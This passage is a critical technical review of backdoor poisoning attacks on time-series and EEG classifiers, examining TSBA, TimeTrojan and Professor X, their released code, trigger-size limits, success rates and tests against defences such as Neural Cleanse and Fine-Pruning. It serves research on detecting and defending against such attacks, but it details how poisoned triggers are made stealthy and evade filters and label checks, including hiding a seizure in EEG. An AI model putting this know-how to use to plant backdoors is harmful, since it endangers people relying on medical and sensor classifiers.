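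The design would be hard to use on EEG with many channels. Jiang and colleagues multiply the number of filters in both layers by the number of channels, so the size of the second layer grows with the square of that number. By this rule, the second layer has about 1.4 million weights for one channel, 310 million for the 15-channel motor-imagery trials that Meng and colleagues used, and 4.3 billion for their 56-channel trials. None of the 13 datasets in the TSBA paper is EEG, but Huang and colleagues later ran the attack on an EEG dataset that records whether a person's eyes are open or closed.

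The generator can also have very little training data. BirdChicken, one of the 13 datasets, contains 40 series. Each round of ten-fold cross-validation trains on 36 of them and tests on the other four. At a 10% poisoning rate, a generator with about 1.5 million weights learns from only three or four series.

The generator also receives no information about the target class, so it can handle only one target at a time. When Huang and colleagues gave each sample its own random target, TSBA's average ASR on a gesture dataset fell from 99% to 12%. They attribute the drop to the generator's limited information about the target.

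Jiang and colleagues describe the triggers as sample-specific, and the generator can produce a different one for each series, but neither loss requires the triggers to differ. An earlier image attack, which they cite, forces each trigger to work only on its own image. TSBA has no such rule, so a generator that gave every series nearly the same trigger would satisfy its objective if that trigger worked.

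TSBA produces triggers much faster than TimeTrojan. In Huang and colleagues' tests on three small datasets, TSBA took 13 to 28 seconds to produce triggers for the training set, while TimeTrojan's genetic algorithm took 2 to 34 hours.

### The limit on the trigger's size

TSBA clips each trigger to 10% of the series' range, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values. If *p* is the trigger that the generator proposes for a series *x*, the altered series at time *t* is

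$$G(x)_t = x_t + \min\big(\xi,\, \max(-\xi,\, p_t)\big), \qquad \xi = 0.1\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min}).$$

If a signal varies between −0.8 and 1.2, its range is 2, so *ξ* is 0.2 and the trigger can change any point by at most 0.2. If the generator outputs changes of +0.35, +0.10 and −0.50 at three points, clipping turns them into +0.20, +0.10 and −0.20.

Because the limit depends on the two most extreme values, a single spike raises it for the whole series. For example, an EEG channel might stay within 20 microvolts of zero except for one eye blink that reaches 180 microvolts. The range is then 200 microvolts, so the clip allows a trigger of up to 20 microvolts everywhere, which is as large as the brain activity in the rest of the recording.

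The clip also doesn't restrict the trigger's shape. In the example with a range of 2 units, a trigger that jumped between +0.2 and −0.2 at every point would pass, even if the original signal were smooth. Jiang and colleagues scaled their power-line noise to 10% of the range and still describe the result as a suspicious sawtooth.

### Two kinds of attacker

Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of TSBA. In TSBA-A, the attacker controls training and runs the whole algorithm, then releases the finished classifier and keeps the generator private to make triggered inputs later.

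In TSBA-B, the attacker only supplies data, training a generator in the same way but using it only to poison 10% of the training samples. The victim then trains a new classifier normally on the poisoned dataset. Realistic poisoned samples would help mainly in TSBA-B, because the victim may inspect the samples before training, by eye or with a backdoor defence.

TSBA-B is harder than TSBA-A because the victim's classifier is not trained alongside the generator and the triggers stay the same throughout the classifier's training. Jiang and colleagues point out that the victim's data also lacks the unaltered versions of the poisoned samples, so, unlike in TSBA-A, the classifier is not trained on the same series both with and without the trigger. Average ASR was about 99% for TSBA-A and 82% for TSBA-B.

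Although the attacker in TSBA-B only supplies data, the algorithm trains the generator on the dataset that the victim will use. Someone who contributes a few recordings to a large collection would not normally have the rest of it. Jiang and colleagues also allow the attacker to know the architecture of the victim's network.

### Is TSBA a GAN?

Jiang and colleagues say in their introduction that TSBA uses GANs to generate backdoored series as realistic as real ones. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* also calls TSBA a GAN-based approach that makes poisoned data look more natural. This is not independent support, because Jiang and all three colleagues also worked on that paper.

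The published algorithm trains a generator and a classifier but no discriminator, so it does not match the name. The paper's tables of network architectures don't list a discriminator either. Neither loss contains a term for how real the altered series looks.

One could argue that the classifier plays the part of the discriminator, since it takes turns with the generator during training. But a GAN's two networks have opposite aims, whereas both of TSBA's networks try to lower the same value. The first sum in the classifier's loss does not involve the generator, so the whole algorithm amounts to

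$$\min_f \min_g \left[ \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \text{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \sum_{x \in D_p} \text{CE}\big(f(G(x)),\, y_t\big) \right].$$

Where a GAN's objective has a maximum, this one has a second minimum, so the generator and classifier cooperate.

Training the generator and classifier toward the same goal may make the poisoned samples less realistic. Most of the chosen series appear in the training data under two labels, one with the trigger and one without. The classifier has to distinguish the two versions to label both correctly, and the generator lowers its own loss by making them easier to distinguish. A GAN's generator, by contrast, is trained to make its output hard to distinguish from real data. The clip keeps TSBA's changes small, and they need not be visible to a person, but the training favors changes that a neural network can detect.

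The training objective does not measure how realistic the poisoned sample looks. As an invented example, suppose the generator could add either a gentle wave or a jagged zigzag to a heartbeat, both within the clip. If the classifier gives the target class a probability of 80% with the wave and 85% with the zigzag, the losses are 0.22 and 0.16 respectively. Training therefore favours the zigzag, even if it looks odd to a cardiologist.

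Jiang and colleagues write that the generator ensures stealthiness and that its triggers become more realistic as training proceeds. Nothing in the stated objective would cause this, and the clip limits only the triggers' size. The triggers may still look natural, but establishing that would require testing the samples.

TSBA trains a trigger generator jointly with the classifier. LIRA, an image attack that Jiang and colleagues cite, also learns its trigger while it poisons the classifier. Huang and colleagues correctly call TSBA a generative approach.

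### The released code

Jiang, Ma, Erfani and Bailey released their code as *TSBA*. The class that builds the generator is named "Noise_GAN", but no file contains a discriminator. The code trains the generator and the classifier on the same cross-entropy loss, as the paper describes. The name may reflect how the project began, or a loose use of "GAN" for any generator trained alternately with another network.

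In the basic version, each round trains the generator for 20 passes over the series it has to alter, then trains the classifier for 5 passes over the altered series and 4 to 12 passes over the clean data. The generator also adds triggers to every training series that already belongs to the target class. With a 10% poisoning rate and a dataset of 100 series split equally between two classes, the code would relabel 10 series from the other class and add triggers to those 10 and to all 50 in the target class. In total, 60 series would carry triggers, far more than the poisoning rate suggests.

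The code also limits the trigger differently. Instead of clipping it to a share of the range, the basic version computes

$$G(x)_t = (1 + 0.1\,p_t)\,x_t,$$

where *p*ₜ lies between −1 and 1. The change at each point is then at most 10% of the signal's value at that point. For a signal that varies between −1 and 1, this allows a change of 0.1 at the peaks and none where the signal crosses zero, which is stricter than the paper's 0.2. For a signal that varies between 9 and 11, the range is the same but the code allows changes of 0.9 to 1.1, about half of the range.

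The difference matters little for single-channel data, because the code first standardises each series to an average of zero, so a 10% change in value can never exceed 10% of the range. The code does not standardise the multichannel data when it loads them, so a signal far from zero could receive a much larger trigger than the limit stated in the paper.

Two other versions of the generator, for attacks on ResNet, a larger classifier, replace the factor of 0.1 with 0.2. In the version for multichannel data, the generator's last layer can also output any positive number, so the trigger's size has no upper limit. Researchers who use this code should therefore measure the triggers' size themselves.

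The released code calculates TSBA's attack success rate on all test series, including those already in the target class. With two equally sized classes and a perfect classifier, a trigger that had no effect would score 50%. The published results may have come from a different version of the code, so the paper's figures may not have this flaw. The released code also has no command for running TSBA-B. It includes a function that could make poisoned training data from a trained generator, but never calls it. That function doesn't apply the 10% limit and would make the trigger about as large as the signal's standard deviation.

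### A universal generator

An ordinary TSBA generator is trained on one dataset, so an attacker has to train a new one for each dataset. Jiang and colleagues also trained a universal generator, which is meant to produce triggers for datasets outside its training data. It has one more layer than the ordinary generator, with 1,024 filters for a single-channel series.

TSBA trains its trigger generator on ten single-channel datasets from a public archive, none of which appear in the main experiments. The algorithm merges the datasets and reorganises their class labels. In each round, it randomly selects series and a target class, then continues training the same generator with the TSBA procedure.

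Because the target keeps changing and the generator does not receive it as an input, the generator cannot specialise in pushing series towards one class. It probably learns to produce patterns that classifiers in general can learn easily, while the classifier learns to connect those patterns with a target. This differs from the random-target test by Huang and colleagues, in which a single classifier had to connect the triggers with many targets at once.

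Jiang and colleagues then used the universal generator to poison 10% of the training data in each of their 13 original datasets, and trained new classifiers as in TSBA-B. For multichannel data, they applied the generator to each channel separately. This avoids the growth in size that would make the ordinary generator impractical for EEG. However, each channel's trigger is generated without using data from the other channels, and in EEG, unrelated changes in neighbouring channels could look unnatural.

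The table compares the universal generator with TSBA-B on five of the 13 datasets. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three classifiers.

| Dataset | CA, clean training | CA, TSBA-B | CA, universal | ASR, TSBA-B | ASR, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdChicken | 94.0 | 88.7 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 94.2 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 86.4 | 85.1 |
| ECG (two channels) | 86.8 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
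| KickvsPunch (62 channels) | 52.1 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| UWave (gestures) | 89.9 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 71.0 |

Across the 13 datasets, the universal generator's average ASR was about 80%, 1.5 percentage points below TSBA-B's, and clean accuracy was about two points higher. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 70%, lower than its results show. Small differences mean little because some datasets are tiny. KickvsPunch has just 26 recordings, and in a few cases the poisoned classifier was more accurate than the clean one.

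A generator trained on the victim's own dataset was hardly better than one trained on unrelated data, so an attacker who only supplies data may not need access to the victim's full dataset. The attacker still needs to get poisoned samples into the training set, and these experiments kept the poisoning rate at 10%.

It is less clear whether the universal triggers resemble real data. Jiang and colleagues say they are as stealthy as the ordinary ones, but report no separate measurements of their size or appearance. Both generators are trained the same way, so training does not push the universal generator to imitate real series any more than it pushes the ordinary one.

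## TSBA: how stealthy its samples proved

Nothing in TSBA's training rewards realism, so only experiments can show whether its poisoned samples look real. Jiang and colleagues claim that neither human inspectors nor strong defences can detect the samples. Their evidence is measurements of trigger size, a few plots and tests of three defences.

### Success rates and lost accuracy

Jiang's team tested the attack on 13 public datasets. Eight have a single channel and include heartbeats, earthquake sensor readings and spectra of wine. The other five have several channels and include gestures, spoken Arabic digits and network traffic. On each dataset, the team attacked a TCN (a convolutional network for sequences), a ResNet and an LSTM (a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time), for a total of 39 settings. They always used the first class in the dataset as the target class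 and set the poisoning rate to 10%.

Some of the datasets are small, so they used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

The three baselines are the fixed triggers described earlier. Two put extreme values over 5% of the series, one at the start and the other over the peaks and troughs. The third is power-line noise, which Jiang's team call static noise. The table gives averages over the 39 settings.

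| Attack | ASR (%) | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values at the start | 52.2 | 6.0 |
| Extreme values over peaks or troughs | 53.9 | 8.5 |
| Static noise | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| TSBA-B (attacker only supplies data) | 81.6 | 4.9 |
| TSBA-A (attacker controls training) | 99.0 | 2.4 |

TSBA-A reached an ASR of 100% in 19 of the 39 settings. For an attacker who only supplies data, the relevant comparison is TSBA-B against static noise, and TSBA-B leads by about eight points. Jiang and colleagues write that TSBA-B has a significantly higher ASR in every setting, but their results include two exceptions. On KickvsPunch, static noise did slightly better against ResNet (75.9% to 75.8%) and LSTM (76.0% to 75.4%).

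Clean accuracy matters for stealthiness because a victim may become suspicious of a model that does worse than expected. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* includes high clean accuracy in its definition of stealthiness. TSBA-B lost about 5 points of clean accuracy on average, with losses in individual settings ranging from 2.3 to 8.1 points.

Someone who trains on a poisoned dataset usually has no clean copy of it, so they may not notice if the poisoning lowers the model's accuracy. They might notice by comparing the model with an earlier one, or with published results if the dataset is a public benchmark.

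Whether a 5-point loss in accuracy is noticed also depends on the size of the test set. The clean models averaged 79% accuracy. At that level, the standard error with 100 test series is about 4 points, so a 5-point loss could easily be mistaken for chance variation. With 1,000 series, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the loss would be noticeable. It would also be noticeable on an easy task. On ArabicDigits, TSBA-B lowered ResNet's accuracy from 99.6% to 94.2%, so the model made about 14 times as many errors. On EEG, where accuracy already varies widely between people, a 5-point loss would be easier to miss.

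Most of the loss probably comes from the wrong labels, since static noise causes about as much loss as TSBA-B. TSBA-A causes less, probably because its attacker also trains on the correctly labelled originals.

### The size of the triggers

The main evidence for stealthiness is the root mean square (RMS) of the triggers. For a trigger *p* with *T* values, added to a series *x*, this is

$$\text{RMS} = \frac{1}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^2}.$$

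The triggers' RMS averaged 2.1% of the series' range across the 13 datasets, although the clip allows up to 10% at every point. For the first seven datasets, all single-channel, it ranged from 0.8% to 2.1% and averaged 1.4%. The other six, five of which are multichannel, must therefore have averaged about 2.9%. Jiang and colleagues also calculated the RMS for only the highest 1% of values, which was between 3.9% and 7.2% for the first seven datasets. The triggers therefore make a few large changes and many small ones.

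*TSBA* contrasts the 2.1% with 10% for static noise. The difference favours TSBA, which had the higher ASR with a much smaller trigger. But the 10% was a chosen setting, and *TSBA* did not test weaker static noise, so the comparison does not show how large a fixed trigger has to be. In the released code, static noise has an RMS of 10% of the range, so its peaks exceed the 10% limit that the paper sets for TSBA's triggers.

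A small share of the range can also be a larger share of the signal's ordinary variation. A series of a few hundred values that resembles random noise has a range of about six standard deviations, so a trigger of 2.1% of the range is about 13% of the standard deviation. Outliers make the difference larger. In the earlier example of an EEG channel that stays within 20 microvolts of zero except for one blink, an average TSBA trigger would be about 4 microvolts.

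Jiang and colleagues report trigger sizes only for TSBA-A, trained against a fourth classifier, FCN. They give no sizes for the three classifiers in their main results or for TSBA-B, where the victim can inspect the poisoned samples. The sizes may well be similar, since the generator is trained the same way in both versions.

A more basic limitation is that RMS compares each altered series with its own original, which a defender does not have. The defender has to judge whether a series looks unusual beside genuine ones. A large trigger that resembles ordinary variation can therefore be harder to spot than a small one that adds something real data never contain. Jiang's team report no statistical comparison between the poisoned samples as a group and real data. One simple option would have been to train a separate network to tell the two apart and report how often it succeeded.

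### Plots, spectra and attention maps

To show that the changes are imperceptible, Jiang's team plotted the waveform and spectrum of two series before and after the attack, one from the heartbeat dataset ECG5000 and one from Earthquakes. The altered curves lie close to the originals. The team also plotted a series from BirdChicken with each type of trigger, and judged TSBA's to be smoother and more natural than the baselines'.

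The researchers selected and judged these examples themselves. They did not ask a cardiologist, a seismologist or anyone else to pick out altered series, so the claim about human inspectors is untested. Two spectra are also too few to reveal a pattern that is faint in each series but common to many. The Professor X paper starts from the objection that triggers designed as waveforms leave unnatural frequencies.

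Huang and colleagues averaged the spectra of TSBA's triggers over a dataset of racket-sport movements and found the changes concentrated at middle and high frequencies. This fits poorly with the description of the triggers as very smooth. However, they trained the triggers against a different network and with random target classes, and they did not measure whether the changes were visible.

Jiang and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an input that most influence a classifier's prediction. They compared the maps for the BirdChicken series under three attacks, each at normal and double strength. Only the two TSBA triggers changed the classifier's prediction. This example is atypical, because static noise had an ASR of 72 to 80% on BirdChicken in the main experiments.

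The maps help explain how the trigger affects the classifier, but they don't show that the trigger is hard to notice. If anything, they could help a defender, because TSBA's trigger visibly disturbed the map, while overwriting the start of the series left it almost as it was for the clean series.

### Tests against three defences

Jiang's team applied Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning to FCN and reported how much ASR and clean accuracy changed. They say the changes are relative to their main results, but those results do not include FCN. The changes match the TCN results, since in several cases the drop equals TCN's original ASR exactly. The table below therefore subtracts the drops from TCN's ASR to give the remaining ASR, in per cent, averaged over the 13 datasets.

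| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values at the start | 52 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Static noise | 75 | 41 | 9 | 3 |
| TSBA-B | 82 | 79 | 77 | 74 |
| TSBA-A | 99 | 98 | 96 | 92 |

The defences clearly worked better against the baselines than against TSBA, but the paper overstates two of its results. Jiang and colleagues write that the defences bring every baseline below 10% ASR, but static noise kept an ASR of 28% to 54% under Neural Cleanse, depending on the dataset. They also write that TSBA's ASR stays above 80%. This is true of TSBA-A, but TSBA-B's ASR was between 64% and 87% under Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and exceeded 80% on only three datasets.

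The static-noise result suggests another reason why TSBA resists Neural Cleanse. The defence searches for an unusually small change, so it is poorly suited to finding a trigger spread over the whole series, a limitation Jiang's team also mention. Some of TSBA's resistance may therefore come from altering the whole series, as static noise also does, and not from the trigger generator.

They also used Neural Cleanse only to repair models, by reconstructing a likely trigger and retraining the model to ignore it. They report the ASR after retraining but not whether Neural Cleanse flagged the models as backdoored, although a flag might be enough for a victim to discard the model.

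How well Fine-Pruning works against TSBA-B depends heavily on the settings. In the 2022 experiments, removing 30% of the neurons lowered TSBA-B's ASR by 3 to 8 points. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* describes a second test on three datasets, with a larger network (ResNet-34) and a different rule for when to stop pruning. In that test, Fine-Pruning reduced ASR from 94–99% to 55–63%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 35 points, so few victims would want to use the repaired model. Defences that train a clean model directly on poisoned data, including one designed partly for time series, reduced ASR much further.

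### How far to trust the success rates

Several of the datasets are too small for precise results. KickvsPunch has only 26 recordings, so each round of cross-validation tests on two or three, and the attacker poisons about two. The clean classifiers were right only 51 to 54% of the time on this two-class dataset, so they had hardly learned the task on which the backdoor was supposed to preserve their accuracy.

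The released code for *TSBA* uses the fixed training and test sets from the public archives, without cross-validation. Three of the training sets have only 16 or 20 series, so a 10% poisoning rate means one or two poisoned samples in each.

Jiang and colleagues also describe their cross-validation incompletely. BirdChicken has 40 series, so one complete pass can only give an accuracy that is a multiple of 2.5%, but they report 96%, 92% and 94%. They probably averaged several runs, but give neither the number of runs nor the variation between them. They also stopped training when ASR and clean accuracy were best on the validation data, and mention no separate test data. If they calculated the final results on the same data, the results are somewhat too high, especially when a test set has only a few series.

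The ASRs from the released code count test series that already belong to the target class, and it is also unclear whether the published ASRs do. This would matter most for the eight datasets with only two classes. Suppose half of the test series belong to the target class and the classifier gets them all right. If the trigger moves 63% of the others into the target class, counting all the series gives an ASR of about 82%, close to TSBA-B's average. A trigger that moved only 4% of the others would score 52%, the average for extreme values at the start.

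The defence tests suggest that the published attack success rates (ASR) exclude series from the target class. When the trigger was extreme values at the start of BirdChicken series, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced ASR from 52% to zero and left clean accuracy at 88%. If ASR included the target class, a rate of zero would mean that the repaired model misclassified every triggered series in that class.

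But the zeros are also hard to explain under the usual definition. After the same attack and defence on Wine, a two-class dataset of 111 series, accuracy was about 55% and ASR was again zero. The model got about 50 clean series wrong, yet never assigned a triggered series from the other class to the target class. A classifier this weak would normally have a fairly high ASR from ordinary errors alone. An ASR of zero could occur if the model almost never predicted the target class, or if the trigger pushed predictions away from it. The baseline results after defence should therefore be treated as approximate at best.

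The released code for the baselines adds the trigger to every training series but changes the labels of only 10%. Most series with the trigger therefore keep their correct labels, which gives the classifier little basis for associating the trigger with the target class. The published results probably come from different code. ArabicDigits has ten classes, so a trigger that the classifier had not learned should score not far above 10% if the classes are of similar size, but the paper reports 52 to 57% for extreme values at the start. Repeating the comparison with the released code without correcting this problem would make TSBA's advantage look larger than it is.

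When Huang and colleagues gave each sample a random target, TSBA's average ASR was below 50% on every dataset except the EEG dataset, Eye. The Eye result is weak evidence that TSBA works on EEG, because Eye has only two classes and a model that ignored the trigger could match a random target about half the time. Clean accuracy on Eye also fell by 12.7 points, which a victim would be much more likely to notice. TSBA was designed for a single target, so these results do not contradict the original ones, but they show that its high ASR and small loss of accuracy depend on the setting.

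### Checks on the training data

The victim in TSBA-B can inspect the training set, but Jiang and colleagues did not test how many poisoned samples a victim could find before training. All three defences they tested start from a trained model. Spectral Signatures, which filters the training set, would have been a more direct test.

The labels of TSBA's poisoned samples may be easier to check than the waveforms. TSBA relabels these samples, so an abnormal heartbeat with a trigger enters the training set as a normal one. Making the trigger smaller does not hide the wrong label, because an abnormal heartbeat changed by only 1 or 2% of its range still looks abnormal to a cardiologist.

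At a 10% poisoning rate, checking a small sample of labels would be enough to find poisoned samples. Each round of cross-validation on ECG5000 trains on about 4,500 heartbeats, of which 450 would be poisoned. If a cardiologist checked 50 at random, about five would have the wrong label, and the chance of drawing none is about 0.5%. The cardiologist could find these errors without seeing the trigger, though some might look like ordinary labelling mistakes.

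A defender could check for Active Poisoning by comparing the labels with the predictions of a classifier trained on trusted data. This check is less certain to work against TSBA, because its triggers may also fool the defender's classifier and make the wrong labels appear correct. Without figures for how often the triggers fool a clean model, it isn't possible to say how well the check would work. It would certainly do badly on datasets such as KickvsPunch, where even a clean classifier is close to guessing.

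The released code for *TSBA* has a clean-label option, which would avoid wrong labels, but the published results cover only the version with changed labels.

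## Professor X: the case for hiding EEG triggers in the spectrum

TSBA limits how far its triggers can move each value of a series, but not which frequencies the triggers contain. In *Professor X*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier attacks on EEG and time series on this point. They propose an attack that alters the spectrum of an EEG trial and argue that its poisoned samples are real because all their frequencies come from real EEG.

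### The frequency objection

Liu and colleagues say that adding a trigger to the waveform inevitably introduces unnatural frequencies into the EEG, even if the waveform looks normal. They make this criticism of the narrow period pulse, TSBA and TimeTrojan. They describe the last two as GAN-based, although neither has a discriminator.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an EEG channel has a root-mean-square strength of 20 microvolts, of which only 0.5 microvolts lies above 60 hertz, where EEG is naturally weak. An attacker adds a trigger of 1 microvolt that lies entirely above 60 hertz. Unrelated signals add up by their squares, so the strength of the whole signal and the power in the band change as follows:

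$$\sqrt{20^2 + 1^2} \approx 20.02, \qquad \frac{0.5^2 + 1^2}{0.5^2} = 5.$$

The whole signal grows by about 0.1%, too little to see in a plot, but the power above 60 hertz increases to five times its original level.

A trigger of this size is small compared with TSBA's. If the signal's range is about six standard deviations, or 120 microvolts, TSBA's average trigger of 2.1% of the range is 2.5 microvolts. Even if only a tenth of that trigger's power were above 60 hertz, it would raise the power there about 3.5 times.

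However, the result depends on which frequency band the trigger is in. In a band where the signal has a strength of 10 microvolts, the 1-microvolt trigger raises the power by only 1%, so "inevitably" is too strong. Editing the spectrum is also not inherently different from editing the waveform. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is additive, so every change to the spectrum amounts to adding some waveform. An attacker could filter TSBA's triggers or train the generator with a penalty for unusual frequencies.

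A defender would also have to allow for natural variation. Tense jaw or forehead muscles raise high-frequency power too, so one trial with five times the usual power is weak evidence of poisoning. A group of such trials would be more suspicious.

Liu and colleagues did not run TSBA or measure its spectrum, so they have not tested their objection to it. They did plot the pulse's effect on EEG spectra using t-SNE, a method that arranges complex data on a two-dimensional map. Jiang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues examined TSBA spectra, but none came from EEG, so they do not show whether the objection holds for EEG.

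### Blending in a real trial

Professor X plants a separate backdoor for every class, so the attacker can choose which class the model outputs. The attacker uses one real trial from each class as that class's trigger, then blends part of its spectrum into other trials of the same class.

The Fourier transform gives each frequency an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets the timing of its peaks. Let *Aₓ(e, f)* be the amplitude of trial *x* at electrode *e* and frequency *f*, and let *A*ₜ*(e, f)* be the trigger's. For chosen sets of electrodes *E* and frequencies *F*, the new amplitude is

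$$A'(e,f) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,A_x(e,f) + \alpha\,A_t(e,f) & \text{if } e \in E \text{ and } f \in F \\ A_x(e,f) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The attacker combines these amplitudes with the original phases and converts the result back into a waveform. In the experiments *α* is 0.8, so the trigger's amplitude gets 80% of the weight. If at some electrode and frequency the trial has an amplitude of 5 and the trigger has 2, the new amplitude is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6.

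This is a clean-label attack, because each poisoned sample receives a trigger from its own class. Liu and colleagues chose this design because experts can recognise some kinds of EEG by their shape. For example, a seizure contains sharp spikes, so a seizure trial labelled "normal" would look wrong. Checking the labels would therefore not help against Professor X, although it could expose TSBA's poisoned samples.

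Clean labels usually make a backdoor harder to plant, but here the blending makes the chosen amplitudes nearly identical in all poisoned samples of a class. This gives the classifier a much steadier cue than noisy brain activity. Once the model is in use, the attacker can blend any class's trigger into any trial. To hide a seizure, the attacker would blend in the trigger for the class of EEG recorded between seizures.

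Liu and colleagues say that attacks which generate each trigger with a neural network are too slow for real-time systems. Professor X doesn't use a network at this stage, but it needs the whole one-second trial to calculate the spectrum, so the attacker would have to intercept each trial after the system has cut it out of the recording. The pulse does not have this limitation because its phases are random.

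### Choosing electrodes and frequencies

Different EEG tasks depend on different electrodes and frequencies, so the choice of *E* and *F* affects the attack. There are about 4.65 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 31 electrodes out of 62, too many to try, so Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which improves choices by trial and reward.

A small network receives the trigger and scores each electrode and frequency. The attacker takes the highest-scoring half of the electrodes and tenth of the frequencies, poisons the data, trains a classifier on it and calculates the reward

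$$R = \text{CA} + 2\,\text{ASR} + 0.3\,d + 0.005\,m.$$

Here *d* is the smallest gap between any two chosen frequencies, and *m* is the position of the lowest one. For frequencies at positions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, *d* is 1 and *m* is 2. The attacker adjusts the network to make high-reward choices more likely, repeats the process for 250 rounds and keeps the best choice.

The term with *d* spreads the frequencies out so that one filter cannot remove them all. The term with *m* favours high frequencies, where changes are harder to see in the waveform. The *d* term has a much larger weight. The frequencies of a one-second trial are 1 hertz apart, so widening the smallest gap by 1 hertz adds as much to the reward as 15 percentage points of ASR, while raising the lowest frequency by 1 hertz adds as much as a quarter of a point.

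Random choices worked fairly well against EEGNet, with an ASR of 77% on emotion data, 86% on motor imagery and 72% on epilepsy. Reinforcement learning raised these to 86%, 100% and 94%. It took 2 to 5 hours, whereas a genetic algorithm took 10 to 31 hours and did no better on any dataset.

The published algorithm calculates the reward on the test data. If the final results come from the same data, the search was partly fitted to that data and the reported ASRs are too high. The random choices involve no search, so their results are a more cautious estimate.

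The algorithm also trains its classifiers on the data that the victim will use. Liu and colleagues describe the attacker as someone who contributes a small number of samples, and such a person might not have the rest of the dataset. However, the attacker does not need to know the victim's network. Choices learned against one network also worked on the other two, where ASR fell by at most 7 points.

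### Success rates on three EEG tasks

The emotion data come from 15 people who watched happy, neutral and sad film clips. In the motor-imagery data, nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The epilepsy data come from 23 children and cover the phases before, during, after and between seizures.

Liu and colleagues poisoned one person's trials, tested on another person and trained on the rest. For epilepsy, they pooled the patients' data and divided it into ten groups, treating each group as one person. Unless they kept each patient within one group, some patients appear in both the training and test data, which makes the test easier.

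They add every class's trigger to every trial, including the trigger for the trial's own class, and count an attack as successful if the model outputs the trigger's class. A trigger with no effect would therefore have an ASR of 33.3% on the emotion data and 25% on the others. The table gives CA and ASR in per cent. The pulse baseline uses a different pulse height for each class.

| Data | Network | CA, no attack | CA, Professor X | ASR, pulse | ASR, Professor X |
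|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | EEGNet | 47.7 | 53.5 | 77.8 | 85.7 |
| Emotion | DeepCNN | 49.7 | 53.4 | 59.6 | 83.2 |
| Emotion | LSTM | 50.6 | 51.9 | 82.4 | 95.4 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 32.7 | 32.3 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 30.1 | 31.5 | 82.9 | 100.0 |
| Motor imagery | LSTM | 26.4 | 26.4 | 53.3 | 96.6 |
| Epilepsy | EEGNet | 50.8 | 47.7 | 81.0 | 94.4 |
| Epilepsy | DeepCNN | 44.3 | 46.9 | 88.5 | 82.8 |
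| Epilepsy | LSTM | 46.2 | 44.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 |

Professor X beat the pulse in eight of the nine settings. Its perfect scores on motor imagery are less impressive because the classifiers had hardly learned the task. The clean models reached 26 to 33% accuracy, and guessing would give 25%. Such low accuracy is easy to preserve, and a classifier that learns little from the brain activity may pick up a steady trigger more readily.

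It is also unclear how much of the ASR is due to the backdoor. Each trigger is a genuine trial of its class, so blending it in could add real features of that class, which a clean model might recognise too. Liu and colleagues list the ASR of clean models as exactly chance, 33.3% or 25.0%, for every network, but a measurement with the actual triggers would be unlikely to produce these values every time. The effect must be small on motor imagery, because the clean models barely recognise the classes, but it could be larger on the other two datasets.

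The poisoning rate is also puzzling. Liu and colleagues define it as the share of the training set that is poisoned, and give it as 40% for the results in the table. But all the poisoned samples come from one person. In the emotion data, one person's trials are used for poisoning, another's for testing and a third's for validation, which leaves 12 people for training. Even if the attacker poisoned all of that one person's trials, they would make up only about 8% of the training set. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 14% for motor imagery and 13% for epilepsy. The 40% may be the share of that person's trials that carry a trigger. If so, the true rate would be about 3 to 6%, and the attack would need far less poisoned data than the stated rate suggests.

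The paper contains other inconsistencies. Its comparison of search methods gives a poisoning rate of 10%, yet the ASRs for reinforcement learning are identical to those in the main results at 40%. A separate set of results for EEGNet at 10% gives lower figures on two of the datasets:

| Stated poisoning rate | Emotion | Motor imagery | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.6 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 71.8 | 100.0 | 73.4 |
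| 40% | 84.9 | 100.0 | 94.4 |

An appendix table on the number of electrodes also lists a motor-imagery ASR of 36.7% in every row, including the row whose settings give 100% elsewhere. These are probably copying errors, but they make small differences between the results hard to trust.

### What the comparison left out

Liu and colleagues excluded TSBA from their experiments, saying that its attacker controls the victim's training and that it can attack only one class. The first reason does not apply to TSBA-B, whose attacker only supplies data. The second is correct, but they could have restricted Professor X to one class for the comparison. They could have used TSBA's universal generator for the 62 electrodes of the emotion data.

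The pulse may also have been at a disadvantage, because a classifier had to tell the classes apart by pulse heights between −0.8 and 0.8 standard deviations. The separate waveforms in the 2023 version of the pulse attack should be easier to distinguish. Liu and colleagues mention them but did not test them.

### Filtering

A trigger hidden in the spectrum has to survive the filters that laboratories routinely apply. Liu and colleagues trained EEGNet on poisoned data after three kinds of preprocessing, with and without the term that spreads the frequencies. The table gives ASR in per cent.

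| Data | Frequencies spread? | No preprocessing | Below 20 Hz removed | Above 30 Hz removed | 25% downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Yes | 85.7 | 82.9 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Emotion | No | 85.9 | 81.6 | 33.3 | 80.7 |
| Motor imagery | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Motor imagery | No | 100.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 99.0 |
| Epilepsy | Yes | 94.4 | 91.4 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Epilepsy | No | 25.0 | 86.4 | 25.0 | 24.9 |

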